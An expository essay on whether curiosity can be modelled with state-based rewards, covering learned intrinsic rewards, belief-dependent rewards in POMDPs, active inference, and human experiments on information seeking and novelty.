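These arguments concern ideal agents. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn, using a reward found by an algorithm instead of designed by hand. Each agent starts with a random policy and spends its "lifetime" on many episodes of one task, learning only from an intrinsic reward that a neural network supplies. Over many lifetimes, a second learning process adjusts the network to maximize the total task reward that agents collect in a lifetime. Only the network carries over from one lifetime to the next.

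The four tasks take place in small grid worlds, and each contains something that the agent has to find out anew in every lifetime:

| Task | What the agent has to find out | Episodes per lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Which cell in four rooms is the invisible goal | 200 |
| Random ABC | Which of three objects has the highest reward | 50 |
| Key-Box | Which of three boxes has the highest reward, when opening any of them takes a key | 5,000 |
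| Non-stationary ABC | Which object is best now, when two of them swap rewards every 250 episodes | 1,000 |

Zheng and colleagues' full reward network has a memory and receives the agent's whole lifetime history. They compared it with a network that receives only the current time step and found that the history was crucial to good performance. They note that all four tasks require some knowledge of the past.

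Random ABC shows why. The objects' values vary between lifetimes: A from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. A sensible agent never touches B, tries A and C once each, and then keeps to the better one. In the lifetime that Zheng and colleagues plot, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The learned reward led the agent to A in the first episode, to C in the second, and back to A from the third on. If the agent started with C instead, the reward led it to A next. The grid looks much the same in every episode, so a reward that depends only on the present step cannot favour C in the second episode and A in the third.

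In Empty Rooms, the learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then only the goal. Bonuses for rarely visited places and hard-to-predict events also encouraged the search, but both kept drawing the agent away from the goal after it had found it. In the last task, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's settled habit a few episodes before the swap, which made the agent's choices more varied and its recovery quicker.

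The comparison is weaker than a proof, since training may have missed a better memoryless reward, and the grid worlds are tiny. It also doesn't settle whether the memory has to be in the reward or the policy. The agents' policies see only the present state, so a record of earlier episodes can guide them directly only through the reward. Zheng and colleagues also trained an agent whose policy had a memory and which received only the task's own reward, and it performed better than the agents with learned rewards. The information in these tasks is useful, and an agent with a memory can seek useful information without any special reward, as the planners at the boxes did. But a memory in the policy is not enough to make an agent seek information it has no use for. The player who has handed in her choice remembers every look perfectly, and still gains nothing from another one unless the reward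 depends on what she knows.

Putting the memory in the reward did have one advantage. The learned rewards still worked for new agents whose left and right or up and down actions were reversed, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents with a different learning algorithm. The rival's policy did badly when the actions were reversed, because it had learned which moves to make rather than what to look for.

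### What "state" leaves out

All of these limits depend on what is left out of the state. Mutti and colleagues build a larger MDP in which each state is the entire history so far. A reward for even coverage, given at the end of the run, is an ordinary fixed reward on those states, and a deterministic policy is optimal for it. Similarly, Aubret and colleagues describe a widely used framework in which the MDP's state is an internal state of the agent instead of the state of the outside world. In that framework, a reward for curiosity is state-based by definition. People who disagree about whether a fixed reward can express curiosity may therefore agree on all the mathematics and only define "state" differently.

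Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, show that the choice of what to include in the agent's state has practical effects. A bonus based on visit counts changes over time for a given state only if the agent cannot see the counts, so they gave agents their own counts as an extra input without changing the bonus formula.

In mazes without a goal, agents that received the counts as input generally explored more. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated moves, three of the learning algorithms tested came close to the best possible score, but only with the counts. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have learned to count on its own, but receiving the counts still helped.

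Including the agent's history in the state makes the set of states much larger. A room of 25 cells has 25 positions, but if the state also records which of the other cells the agent has visited, there can be about 420 million states. Prajapat and colleagues warn that the number grows exponentially when the state includes everything the agent has visited. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for even coverage in a single run is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes one that replaces a reward on the whole path with a series of ordinary problems with fixed rewards, much as Hazan and colleagues did for even coverage.

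The state of the world sometimes shows whether someone has already looked. A wrapped present looks different after someone opens it, so a fixed reward for changing it from wrapped to unwrapped applies only once and fades as curiosity does. An observer who saw only people opening presents they had received could fit such a reward to their behavior. The reward would fail for the person who wrapped the present, who has no reason to open it because they know what is inside, even though the present is in the same state for both people. To tell the two apart, the observer needs to know what each has already seen, and a record of world states and actions that begins with the wrapped present on the table does not contain that information.

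## Rewards over beliefs, and how far they reduce to rewards over states

The person who wrapped a present and the person who received it face the same world state but hold different beliefs about what is inside. The most direct way to represent the difference in their curiosity is to let the reward depend on those beliefs. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduces the ρ-POMDP, which keeps the states, actions and observations of a POMDP but replaces the reward R(s, a) with ρ(b, a), which depends on the belief and the action. An ordinary reward is the special case in which ρ is the average of R over the belief.

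The usual choice for ρ is negative entropy, which is highest when the agent is certain and lowest when it thinks every state equally likely. Araya-López and colleagues motivate it with the search for a hidden object, where an agent that has searched every place but one knows where the object is without having seen it. *From Reactive to Active Sensing* (Veiga and Renoux, 2023) describes the same problem for a robot that tracks an intruder. A robot rewarded for being in the intruder's room gains nothing by working out which room that is and has to go there, while a robot rewarded for certainty can stop once it has found all the other rooms empty.

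### Planning with a reward for knowing

The planner's recursion hardly changes:

V(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function V is convex whenever the belief reward ρ is, so an agent with such a reward never expects to lose by receiving free information. If ρ is strictly convex, as negative entropy is, the agent expects to gain even from information it cannot use.

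A negative-entropy reward makes the computation harder. With an ordinary reward, the planner can store V as a finite set of straight lines, one for each plan worth considering. Negative entropy is a curve, which no finite set of lines reproduces everywhere, so Araya-López and colleagues replace it with some of its tangents, lines that touch the curve at one point and lie below it elsewhere. At each step the planner has to choose among the tangents as well as the plans, so five tangents give it five times as many candidate lines. The resulting error in V is bounded. For example, if the tangents are never off by more than 0.05 and γ is 0.9, V is off by at most 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

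A robot that moves through continuous space often represents its belief as a set of sample positions. Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2023), in *No Compromise in Solution Quality*, point out that the usual estimates of the belief's entropy take four times as much computation when the number of samples doubles. The planner has to repeat this computation for every future belief it considers, and the number of those beliefs grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Many fast planners simulate one sample at a time, which is enough to average a state-based reward but not to measure how spread out the samples are. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) adapts a planner of this kind by simulating extra samples in parallel, and proves that the adapted planner converges.

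Negative entropy rewards an agent for being certain, at every step for as long as the certainty lasts. The player who wondered where the button was got her reward for becoming more certain. These sound like different motives, but an observer may be unable to tell them apart. If Hₜ is the agent's entropy at step t, the total discounted reward for lost uncertainty can be rearranged:

Σₜ γᵗ (Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁) = H₀ − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Hₜ₊₁

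The agent's actions cannot affect H₀. So if γ is 0.9 and the game never ends, rewarding the agent 10 for each nat it learns produces the same behavior as penalizing it 1 per step for each nat it still lacks. This is reward shaping again, applied to beliefs instead of world states.

The two rewards can favour different actions if the agent's actions make it less certain and one reward counts only the information its sensors add. Suppose a robot's position is uncertain by 2 bits. A fast move raises this to 5 bits, and a sensor reading then removes 3. A slow move raises it to 3 bits, and the reading removes 2. A reward for the information the sensor adds favours the fast move, although it leaves 2 bits of uncertainty and the slow move leaves only 1. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, prefer negative entropy for this reason.

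### Rewarding guesses instead of beliefs

Araya-López and colleagues defend rewarding information directly because designers often separate the search for information from its use. For example, a surveillance robot may notice something suspicious while a human operator decides what to do about it. This is their reply to an objection they raise themselves, that information is always a means to something else, so a properly specified problem never needs a reward for having it.

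Matthijs Spaan and colleagues keep this separation without putting beliefs into the reward. In their POMDP with information rewards (POMDP-IR), the agent guesses the hidden state alongside each ordinary action. The guess doesn't affect the world, but the agent receives an ordinary state-based reward if the guess is correct. Renoux, Veiga and colleagues explain in *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (2020) how to set the rewards when the agent may also decline to guess. If a designer wants a guess only when the agent is more than 90% sure, the reward can be 1 for a right guess and −9 for a wrong one. At a belief of 0.9, guessing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as declining.

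Rewards for guesses can reproduce the behaviour of the player who was curious about the button. Suppose that, instead of receiving 10 for each nat of uncertainty she loses, she is rewarded for one guess, made when she stops looking. A cautious guess earns 4.70 if it is right and −9.16 if it is wrong, a bold guess earns 6.33 if it is right and −21.40 if it is wrong, and abstaining earns 0.

| Belief in the favoured box | Ten times the nats lost since even odds | Cautious guess | Bold guess | Abstaining |
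|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −2.23 | −7.54 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 4.69 | 3.88 | 4.69 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 6.93 | 4.70 | 6.33 | 0 |

The reward for lost uncertainty is a curve when plotted against the belief, and the expected payoff of each guess is a straight line that touches the curve once. The line touches at a belief t if the payoff is 10 × (ln 2 + ln t) for a right guess and 10 × (ln 2 + ln(1 − t)) for a wrong one. The cautious guess touches the curve at 0.80, the bold one at about 0.94, and abstaining at 0.50.

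If the player with these options considers one look at a time, as before, she looks exactly when the curious player would. After one look, a second raises her expected payoff by 1.26, more than the 1 she loses by looking. After two answers that agree, a third look would add only 0.27, so she stops. This match depends on the bold guess. Without it, the second look would add only 0.71, and she would stop after the first.

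In *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) prove that whenever a belief-based reward is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief, there is a POMDP-IR in which every policy, combined with the best guess at each step, has the same value. The converse also holds. Matching negative entropy exactly at every possible belief would require infinitely many guesses, one for each belief. But an agent that starts from a known belief and has a limited number of steps, actions and possible observations can reach only finitely many beliefs, so one guess for each of those makes the match exact at every belief it can reach.

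Designers usually offer far fewer guesses, often one per state, with a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, calculate how far this falls short of negative entropy. After a constant shift that has no effect on behaviour, the gap is at most

ln(e + n − 1) − 1

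nats for n possible states. With two states this is 0.31. With 50 it is 2.9, while entropy itself can never exceed 3.9, so the bound then guarantees very little. Even the small gap for two states can change what an agent does. At the boxes, a guess that earns 1 or 0 gives no reason to take a second look by itself, because the player will be right 80% of the time with or without it. Adding more kinds of guess shrinks the gap towards zero.

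An agent rewarded for correct guesses also doesn't have to calculate its belief. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks on recordings of people walking through a shopping mall. One network chose which of ten cameras to consult, the other guessed where the person was, and the first received a reward when the second was right. The pair tracked people better than a network rewarded for choosing a camera that showed the person. That network could never earn a reward by inferring where someone out of view had gone. Training the pair required the people's true positions, because a guess can earn a reward only if something in the system depends on the right answer.

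This requirement matters more when the method is used to explain people. Guesses turn curiosity into instrumental information-seeking, because each look improves a later choice. That fairly describes a robot whose operators really do ask where everyone is. But someone who pays to learn a lottery result early makes no guess that an observer can record. To explain the payment this way, the observer has to assume a silent guess whose payoff depends on the truth, even if the guesser never learns it. These imaginary guesses fit the behaviour only because they restate a reward on the belief.

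### Putting the past, or the belief, into the state

An observer can also leave the agent's actions alone and enlarge the state, as Mutti and colleagues did by including the whole history. Sometimes a smaller addition is enough. For the player who wonders about the button, adding a count of her looks is not enough, but adding the lead of one box over the other is, and the lead takes only five values if she always stops at a lead of two. But the same reward works only for players who start at even odds. A player whose friend has given her a tip holds a different belief at the same lead, so she would need a different reward.

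Few problems have such a convenient summary, and Araya-López and colleagues rejected putting the whole history into the state because the number of possible histories grows so fast. The belief is more compact, but it varies continuously. Even if probabilities are restricted to multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs over two states, 92,378 over ten, and about 131 million over 25.

Simpler summaries of an agent's beliefs lose information. Veiga and Renoux describe a model whose state includes only a rounded measure of the agent's entropy. This measure shows how uncertain the agent is but not what it is uncertain about, and the model covers when to sense but not where. Models of exploring mice use only the last few locations as their summary.

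Adding beliefs to the state also changes what the reward means. Anyone in the room could satisfy a reward for a threaded needle, but a reward for knowing how the lamp's switch works requires a change in one particular woman. If a robot learned this reward from her and treated "the switch is understood" as a fact about the room, it might examine the switch and leave her as curious as before. The state therefore has to record whose belief it contains. An observer can count her visits to the lamp from a video of the room, but must reconstruct her belief from what she could see and what she thought beforehand.

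### How much should a nat be worth?

A designer who rewards information has to decide how large the reward should be. Active inference, which already includes an information bonus, offers a fixed answer. Its agents minimise a quantity called expected free energy, G. In the version that Cooper and Velasquez use, G for a final choice is minus its expected reward, and for a look it is

G(look) = c − I(b) + Σₒ Pr(o | b) minₐ G(a, b′)

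Here c is the penalty for looking, I(b) is the expected information gain in nats, and the last term is the average free energy of the best action after each answer. Reversing the signs turns this into the recursion of a ρ-POMDP in which the agent earns one unit of reward per nat for every look and no bonus for final choices. Cooper and Velasquez prove that the two agents make the same choices when there is no discounting, the horizon is finite, and looking doesn't change the hidden state. A CT scan meets the last condition, but a biopsy doesn't, because it removes tissue.

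They present the weight of one as derived from the theory, so it needs no tuning. In active inference's usual form, preferences are logarithms of probabilities, so reward and information share a unit. Cooper and Velasquez, however, put the task's rewards into the formula, which makes the relative weight of information depend on how those rewards are scaled. If the designer counts all rewards and costs in pence instead of pounds, an ordinary planner behaves as before, but information becomes a hundred times less important to the active inference agent. They also cite work showing that a simple extension of free energy into the future does not make an agent explore, so the information term depends on how one defines the objective.

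A weight of one did well in most of the tests but was not always the best. In one test, an agent crossed a grid with eight rocks and had to decide which were worth sampling. It earned 11.75 on average with no bonus, 19.57 with a weight of one and 20.82 with a weight of five.

Cooper and Velasquez's formula for the net gain from one look at even odds also covers an agent with a bonus of w per nat. Such an agent looks before committing itself if

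w > [c − (p − ½)(R⁺ − R⁻)] ÷ I

where p is again the accuracy of the look, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the rewards for a right and a wrong choice. A negative threshold means that looking is worthwhile for the task's reward alone. This is so at the tiger's doors, where the formula gives about −139 (the paper prints −5.04, which does not follow from it).

The same algebra applies to the boxes, where a look costs 1 and supplies 0.193 nats:

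| Situation | Threshold for w | Agent with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is worth 10 | −10.4 | Looks |
| The prize is worth 3 | 0.52 | Looks, and loses 0.1 of task reward on average |
| The player has already handed in her choice | 5.2 | Does not look |

In the last case the answer can no longer affect the outcome, so the threshold is c ÷ I. This suggests that we can measure curiosity in the strict sense by raising the price of a useless look until the person stops paying. Someone who will pay up to 2 for 0.193 nats has a weight of about 10. The measure assumes that people value every nat equally, whatever it is about.

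### Knowledge that people would rather not have

A reward for certainty can make an agent seek information, or forgo it if getting it means giving up too much other reward, but it can never make an agent refuse information that it could get without giving anything up. People sometimes do refuse such information. *Anticipatory Utility* describes an economic model of AIDS policy that accounts for people's fear of being tested, and a scheme to encourage testing despite that fear.

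Economists had a theory for such cases before the ρ-POMDP existed. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended expected utility to the feelings people have while they wait for uncertainty to resolve. For example, suppose a man thinks he has a 10% chance of being ill, and his dread is 10p², where p is the probability he assigns to being ill. His dread is now 0.1. A conclusive test has a 10% chance of raising it to 10 and a 90% chance of removing it, so his expected dread after the test is 1, an increase of 0.9. If early treatment would be worth 5 to him when ill, the test adds only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 through better choices, so he refuses it. If treatment would be worth 20, the test adds 2, so he takes it.

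His reward, −10p², is concave, meaning it bends downwards, whereas negative entropy bends upwards. No set of guesses can reproduce it, because the highest of several straight lines is always convex. A belief-based reward need not be convex. Veiga and Renoux report that Fehr and colleagues developed planning methods for non-convex rewards, as long as they do not change too steeply.

Entropy also ignores which outcome a person thinks is more likely. A man who gives himself a 10% chance of being ill is as uncertain as one who gives himself 90%, but they may feel very differently about a test. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates curiosity, the desire to answer questions that have caught one's attention, from the desire to savour good news and ignore bad. On this account, a student who is equally unsure of two exam results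 might open the one she expects to be good and leave the other sealed.

In the theory behind their account, set out in *Information Gaps* (Golman and Loewenstein, 2018), utility depends on material payoffs, on beliefs and on how much attention a person gives to those beliefs. Two people with the same belief about an unopened letter may therefore act differently if one has just been reminded of it. A model that rewards only the belief would treat them as identical.

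Caplin and Leahy also found that anticipation can make people's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose a man books an expensive holiday partly for the pleasure of looking forward to it. On the day of departure that pleasure is over, and the trip alone may no longer seem worth its price. His anticipation depends on what he expects to do himself, and if he foresees that he will cancel, he has nothing to look forward to. By contrast, the belief in a ρ-POMDP concerns only what is hidden now, so the planner can work backwards from the end as usual.

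These theories fit more behaviour than entropy does, but their flexibility also makes them harder to test. An observer who can choose any utility over beliefs can explain both someone who opens a letter and someone who burns it unread. The explanation is testable only if the observer fixes the shape of the utility in advance and then changes what the person believes or how useful the information is.

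### What "requires belief-based rewards" can mean

Curiosity requires a reward over beliefs only under certain modeling assumptions. If the world states and recorded actions are taken as given, and no later choice depends on the answer to a person's question, then no fixed reward on those states and actions can make looking worthwhile while she is unsure but not once she is certain. The proof needs all of these conditions, and each way of reducing belief rewards to state rewards drops one of them. Letting the person guess adds actions whose success depends on the answer, while including her belief in the state lets an ordinary reward depend on it.

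How strictly beliefs are needed also depends on the motive. If an agent values certainty, rewards for guesses can approximate the belief-based reward as closely as the designer likes. If a man avoids a test because he dreads the result, they cannot, and the belief has to appear in either the reward or the state. A fixed penalty for taking tests would predict his refusal today, but it would also wrongly predict that he would refuse the same test if he already knew the result and had nothing left to dread.

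## What experiments show about human curiosity

To test whether people want information for its uses, experimenters can vary how useful it is. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, did this by varying how many choices people had left. In their horizon task, a player chooses between two slot machines that give from 1 to 100 points. One gives more on average, but she doesn't know which. The experimenters dictate her first four plays, and in some games they make her try one machine once and the other three times. She then makes either one free choice or six.

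The test is her first free choice. If it is also her last, someone who cares only about points has no reason to favour the less familiar machine, but with six choices she has five more chances to use what it teaches her. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, describe this choice with a version of the exponential rule:

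p(left) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(ΔR + A ΔI + B) ÷ (√2 σ)])

Here ΔR is how much more the left machine has paid on average so far. ΔI is 1 if the left machine is the less familiar one, −1 if the right one is, and 0 if the player has tried both equally often. B is the player's general bias toward the left machine, σ is the noise in her choices, and A is an information bonus measured in points. If A is 5 and B is 0, she picks the less familiar machine half the time when it has paid 5 points less on average.

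In data from 46 people, participants sought more information when they could use it, as a planner with a state-based reward would. A was larger with six choices than with one (t = 6.53, where chance alone would rarely give a value above 2). But σ also rose, meaning that choices were noisier in long games. An observer who assumed the same σ throughout could mistake this noise for a weaker interest in points. Feng and colleagues used response times to trace the extra noise, and concluded that it arose mainly because differences in payout had less influence on the decision. People deciding on weaker evidence contributed much less.

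The player has tried the less familiar machine fewer times and is also less certain about its average payout. Payouts vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points, so an estimate of that average is typically off by 8 points after one play and 4.6 after three. The task therefore cannot show whether people respond to the count or to their uncertainty. It may also be of little use for identifying who is curious in daily life. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports that measures of exploration from slot-machine tasks correlate with each other but not with personality questionnaires.

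### Paying for an answer with no use

The experiments in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* offered people information they could not use. In each round, a lottery paid 20 cents or nothing, at even odds. While they waited for the result, participants watched five cards turn over one at a time, from one of two sets. In one set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss, while in the other, the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only if the participant won. Neither set affected the lottery.

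The first 40 participants chose the informative set in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings for it. When it was free, they chose it well over half the time, although someone who cared only about money would have been indifferent. They still chose it sometimes at every price, but occasional mistakes would produce that too. A comparison of two models gives better evidence. One model values the cards only for money. The other shrinks the value of the future whenever the outcome is uncertain:

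V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) [R(s′, s, a) + V(s′) × exp(−k H(s′))]

H is the entropy of the outcome in bits, given the cards so far, and k is a person's aversion to uncertainty. With only one card, the uninformative set would be worth 10 × exp(−k), and the informative set, at price c, would be worth (20 − c) ÷ 2. The person would buy the information if c were less than 20 × (1 − exp(−k)), so with k at 0.1 she would pay 1 cent but not 3. This model fit 37 of the 40 participants better, and it still did better overall when Bennett and colleagues left out the rounds with free information. The model is formally an MDP, but its states are the cards that the person has seen, so they already contain her belief.

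A second experiment, with 40 more people, varied how fast the cards turned over. People chose the informative set somewhat more often when it resolved their uncertainty sooner, though the price mattered far more than the speed.

Later experiments show that uncertainty explains only part of what people will pay for information. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, people paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about an uncertain outcome and 0.72 cents for information about an outcome that was already certain. A penalty on entropy predicts that people would pay nothing when the outcome is certain. A constant liking for looking would explain the 0.72 cents, but not the extra 0.34 cents people paid when the outcome was uncertain. People may have both motives, and an experimenter who tested only uncertain outcomes would have attributed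 the whole payment to curiosity.

How much people want information also depends on the stakes. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could accept pain to learn the result of a predetermined coin flip at once, and they accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials. They were more willing when the expected winnings were higher and when the two possible rewards were further apart, even though a coin flip carries one bit of uncertainty whatever the sums involved. Bennett and colleagues' formula multiplies the uncertainty penalty by the expected winnings, so it accounts for the effect of expected winnings but not for the effect of the gap between rewards. A price per nat measured in one lottery may therefore not apply to another.

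Making an answer harder to get can also reduce how much people look for it without making them less curious. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that people were just as curious about an answer when they expected it to take more effort. This supports the usual practice of treating the effort of looking as a separate term to subtract from the reward for finding out.

### Five candidates for an intrinsic reward

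A lottery raises a single question, which one answer settles. When people explore a new place or learn a skill, there is often no such question, and researchers have proposed several intrinsic rewards that might guide them. Imagine a button that shows one of 50 pictures at random each time someone presses it:

| Reward | Formula | What it depends on | Its value after thousands of presses |
|---|---|---|---|
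| Novelty | −ln p(s) | Visit history | At least 3.9 |
| Surprise | −ln p(s′ given s, a) | The belief about what follows, and what does follow | 3.9 |
| Information gain | D(p before ‖ p after) | The change in belief | Close to 0 |
| Learning progress | Early score − late score, ignoring the sign | The record of recent successes and failures | Close to 0 |
| Empowerment | max I(S′; A) in state s | The world state and the workings of the world | 0 |

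*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the first three formulas. For novelty, p(s) is the share of past time that the person has spent in state s. If the pictures come up equally often, each takes up at most 2% of her time, so her novelty reward never falls below −ln 0.02, or 3.9, however long she presses. For surprise, p is the probability she gave to the next state before seeing it. Once she has learned that all 50 pictures are equally likely, every press still gives a surprise reward of ln 50, or 3.9.

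The information-gain reward is the size of the shift in her estimate of those probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the sum of p before × ln(p before ÷ p after) over the possible outcomes. If one observation moves her estimate from 50–50 to 80–20, the reward is 0.22. After thousands of presses, another picture hardly changes her estimate, so the reward shrinks toward zero.

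Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, measure learning progress over a person's latest 15 attempts at an activity, as the size of the difference between the share of correct answers in the first ten and in the last nine. Nobody gets better at predicting a random picture, so this reward stays low at the button.

Empowerment measures how much control a person has over what happens next. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) apply several of these measures to free play. They define empowerment as the greatest possible mutual information between the action and the next state. If four keys each reliably lead to a different place, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four lead to the same random mixture of places, it is zero. *From Curiosity to Competence*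 (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where an agent cannot control where it ends up.

The button is a version of the noisy-TV problem, in which a reward for surprise or novelty keeps an agent in front of a source of randomness. The display of random digits and colours in Viteri and colleagues' example is another version. An environment with such a source can therefore help identify a person's motive.

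### What people do with a source of noise

Modirshanechi and colleagues built a noisy TV into a maze of 61 images. Clicking one of three disks under an image led to another image. A path of six images led to a goal, but one disk at the fourth image led into a region of 50 other images. Inside that region, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to a random image in the region.

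The participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the maze was arranged so that in practice everyone reached the same goal every time, and its value differed from person to person. Participants who had found the 2-franc goal therefore had good reason to look for a better one, unlike those who had found the 4-franc goal.

The researchers analysed data from 57 people. Those with the 2-franc goal searched the longest and spent the most time in the random region. They searched about as long before their fifth success as before their second. Some of those with the 4-franc goal also kept returning to the random images. Later, 30 of the 57 drew every link on the path correctly, so many could have gone straight to the goal.

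An agent that seeks information gain would have lost interest in the random region after learning how it worked. The researchers fitted four models, which differed only in their intrinsic reward, to two thirds of the participants and tested them on the remaining third. The novelty model best predicted most people's choices, ahead of the models with information gain, surprise and no intrinsic reward. It predicted more than 40% of individual choices on the first search and more than 60% on the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers did not test empowerment, which would have favoured the path. Most images on the path gave a choice of three certain outcomes, or 1.58 bits, while those in the random region gave 1 bit.

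Most of these people were looking for money, so they may have sought novelty as a way to find it rather than for its own sake. Only the 17 people with the 4-franc goal had nothing to gain. The novelty model also has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present it more as a summary of people's choices than as a theory of how they think. *Novelty is not surprise* reports an earlier maze experiment, without a random region, in which novelty also explained exploration best. It suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if asked to draw an accurate map.

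In Ten and colleagues' experiment, 382 participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, and found out at once whether they were right. In three of the four families of monsters, a monster's appearance determined which food it liked, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the preference was random, so this family was a source of noise that nobody could learn to predict. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, participants made 250 more on whichever families they chose. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and left the other 186 free to do as they pleased.

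Those preparing for the test spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, where they could learn nothing. Those with no test to prepare for spent 23% there and favoured the easiest family, which got 33% of their guesses. Even so, 52 of these 186 people mastered all three learnable families.

Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of a family as a weighted sum of a person's recent score and recent learning progress on it. This model fit more than 70% of people in each group better than a model with either term alone. All three learnable families were mastered by 64% of the people whose choices mainly followed progress, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to families on which they scored badly, because the latter spent more time on the random family.

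Noise can raise the measure of progress, because the measure ignores the sign of the difference between the earlier and later parts of the 15 attempts. Someone who guesses at random will do better in one part than the other by luck, which gives an average progress score of about 0.14. A family that she has mastered gives zero. Real learning gives more than either. If she gets three of the first six guesses right and then all nine of the rest, her success rate is 0.7 in the earlier part and 1 in the later part, a difference of 0.3. A person who follows this measure would therefore prefer a family she is learning to a random one, and a random one to one she has already mastered.

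The results of these two experiments seem to conflict on whether noise holds people's attention. One possible reason is that the random region kept presenting rarely seen images and gave people no score, while in the monster game people learned after every guess whether they were right. Novelty and progress can also act together. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People stayed longer where they were making more progress, and chose where to go next by how much progress they expected and how new the place looked. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in 102 four-year-olds who guessed where cartoon characters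 were hiding.

### Options for later

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them in pairs to make new elements, up to a total of 720. The game gives no prizes. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million combinations that 29,493 people tried.

An element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can help make. Combining life with clay makes a human, which can help make 83 others, while combining life with space makes an alien, which can help make only a UFO. A player who just wants her next attempt to succeed has no reason to prefer either combination, but a player who seeks empowerment makes the human. A player who seeks information gain has no reason to combine life with clay if she is already sure of the result, and should test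 a pair whose result she can't predict.

The rival explanation in the study was a bonus for elements that the player had seldom used:

U = √(log T ÷ (t + 1))

T is the number of attempts so far, and t is the number of times the player has used the element. After 158 attempts (the average), an unused element has a bonus of 2.25, and one used eight times has a bonus of 0.75. Brändle and colleagues call the bonus a measure of uncertainty, but it depends only on these two counts.

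Players do not know which combinations work, so the researchers used neural networks to estimate what a person might expect from each pair. They compared each combination a player chose with a random available alternative. Both measures helped to predict the choice, but empowerment had a larger coefficient (0.38) than the count-based bonus (0.22). People were also more likely to keep playing after making elements with many uses.

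Some of this effect comes from a preference for combinations that work, because a failed combination creates nothing and so has no empowerment. When the researchers compared successful choices only with other successes, and failures only with other failures, empowerment still predicted choices, but with a coefficient of just 0.08.

Another experiment showed that players relied on what they knew about the world. The researchers made two smaller games with the same rules, one with familiar names and pictures for the elements and the other with invented names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment predicted choices in the first game (0.30, with 97 players) but not in the second (−0.05, with 98 players), where players could not guess which elements would be useful. The count-based bonus had the same small effect in both (0.09).

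Unlike the other candidates, empowerment is a fixed function of the world state. The element "human" leads to 83 elements no matter who makes it or how often they have made it before. A player who is unsure what she will get can average this number over her beliefs, as with any state-based reward. An observer inferring her rewards could therefore represent a wish for more options with an ordinary reward, even though that wish makes people explore.

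The observer may not need empowerment to explain the player's choices. A player who planned ahead and only wanted to collect as many elements as possible would also make the human before the alien. In the two smaller games, the researchers paid people for each new element, so planning for the payment could also explain their choices.

### Counts, learning rates and current uncertainty

People's payments to learn lottery results partly fit the view that curiosity is a wish to be less uncertain, which a reward on the person's current belief could represent. In the other experiments, novelty and learning progress predicted choices. Neither depends on current uncertainty, so a reward on current belief is not enough to represent curiosity.

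Suppose two people have each answered 12 of their last 15 questions correctly. The first got the first three wrong, so her score rose from 0.7 in the first ten questions to 1 in the last nine, a learning progress of 0.3. The second got the third, eighth and thirteenth wrong, so her score went from 0.8 to 0.78, a learning progress of 0.02. If both assume that their chance of being right never changes, the order of the answers doesn't matter, and Bayes' rule gives them the same belief about that chance. A reward based on this belief would be the same for both people, while a reward based on learning progress would give the first more reason to stay with the activity than the second.

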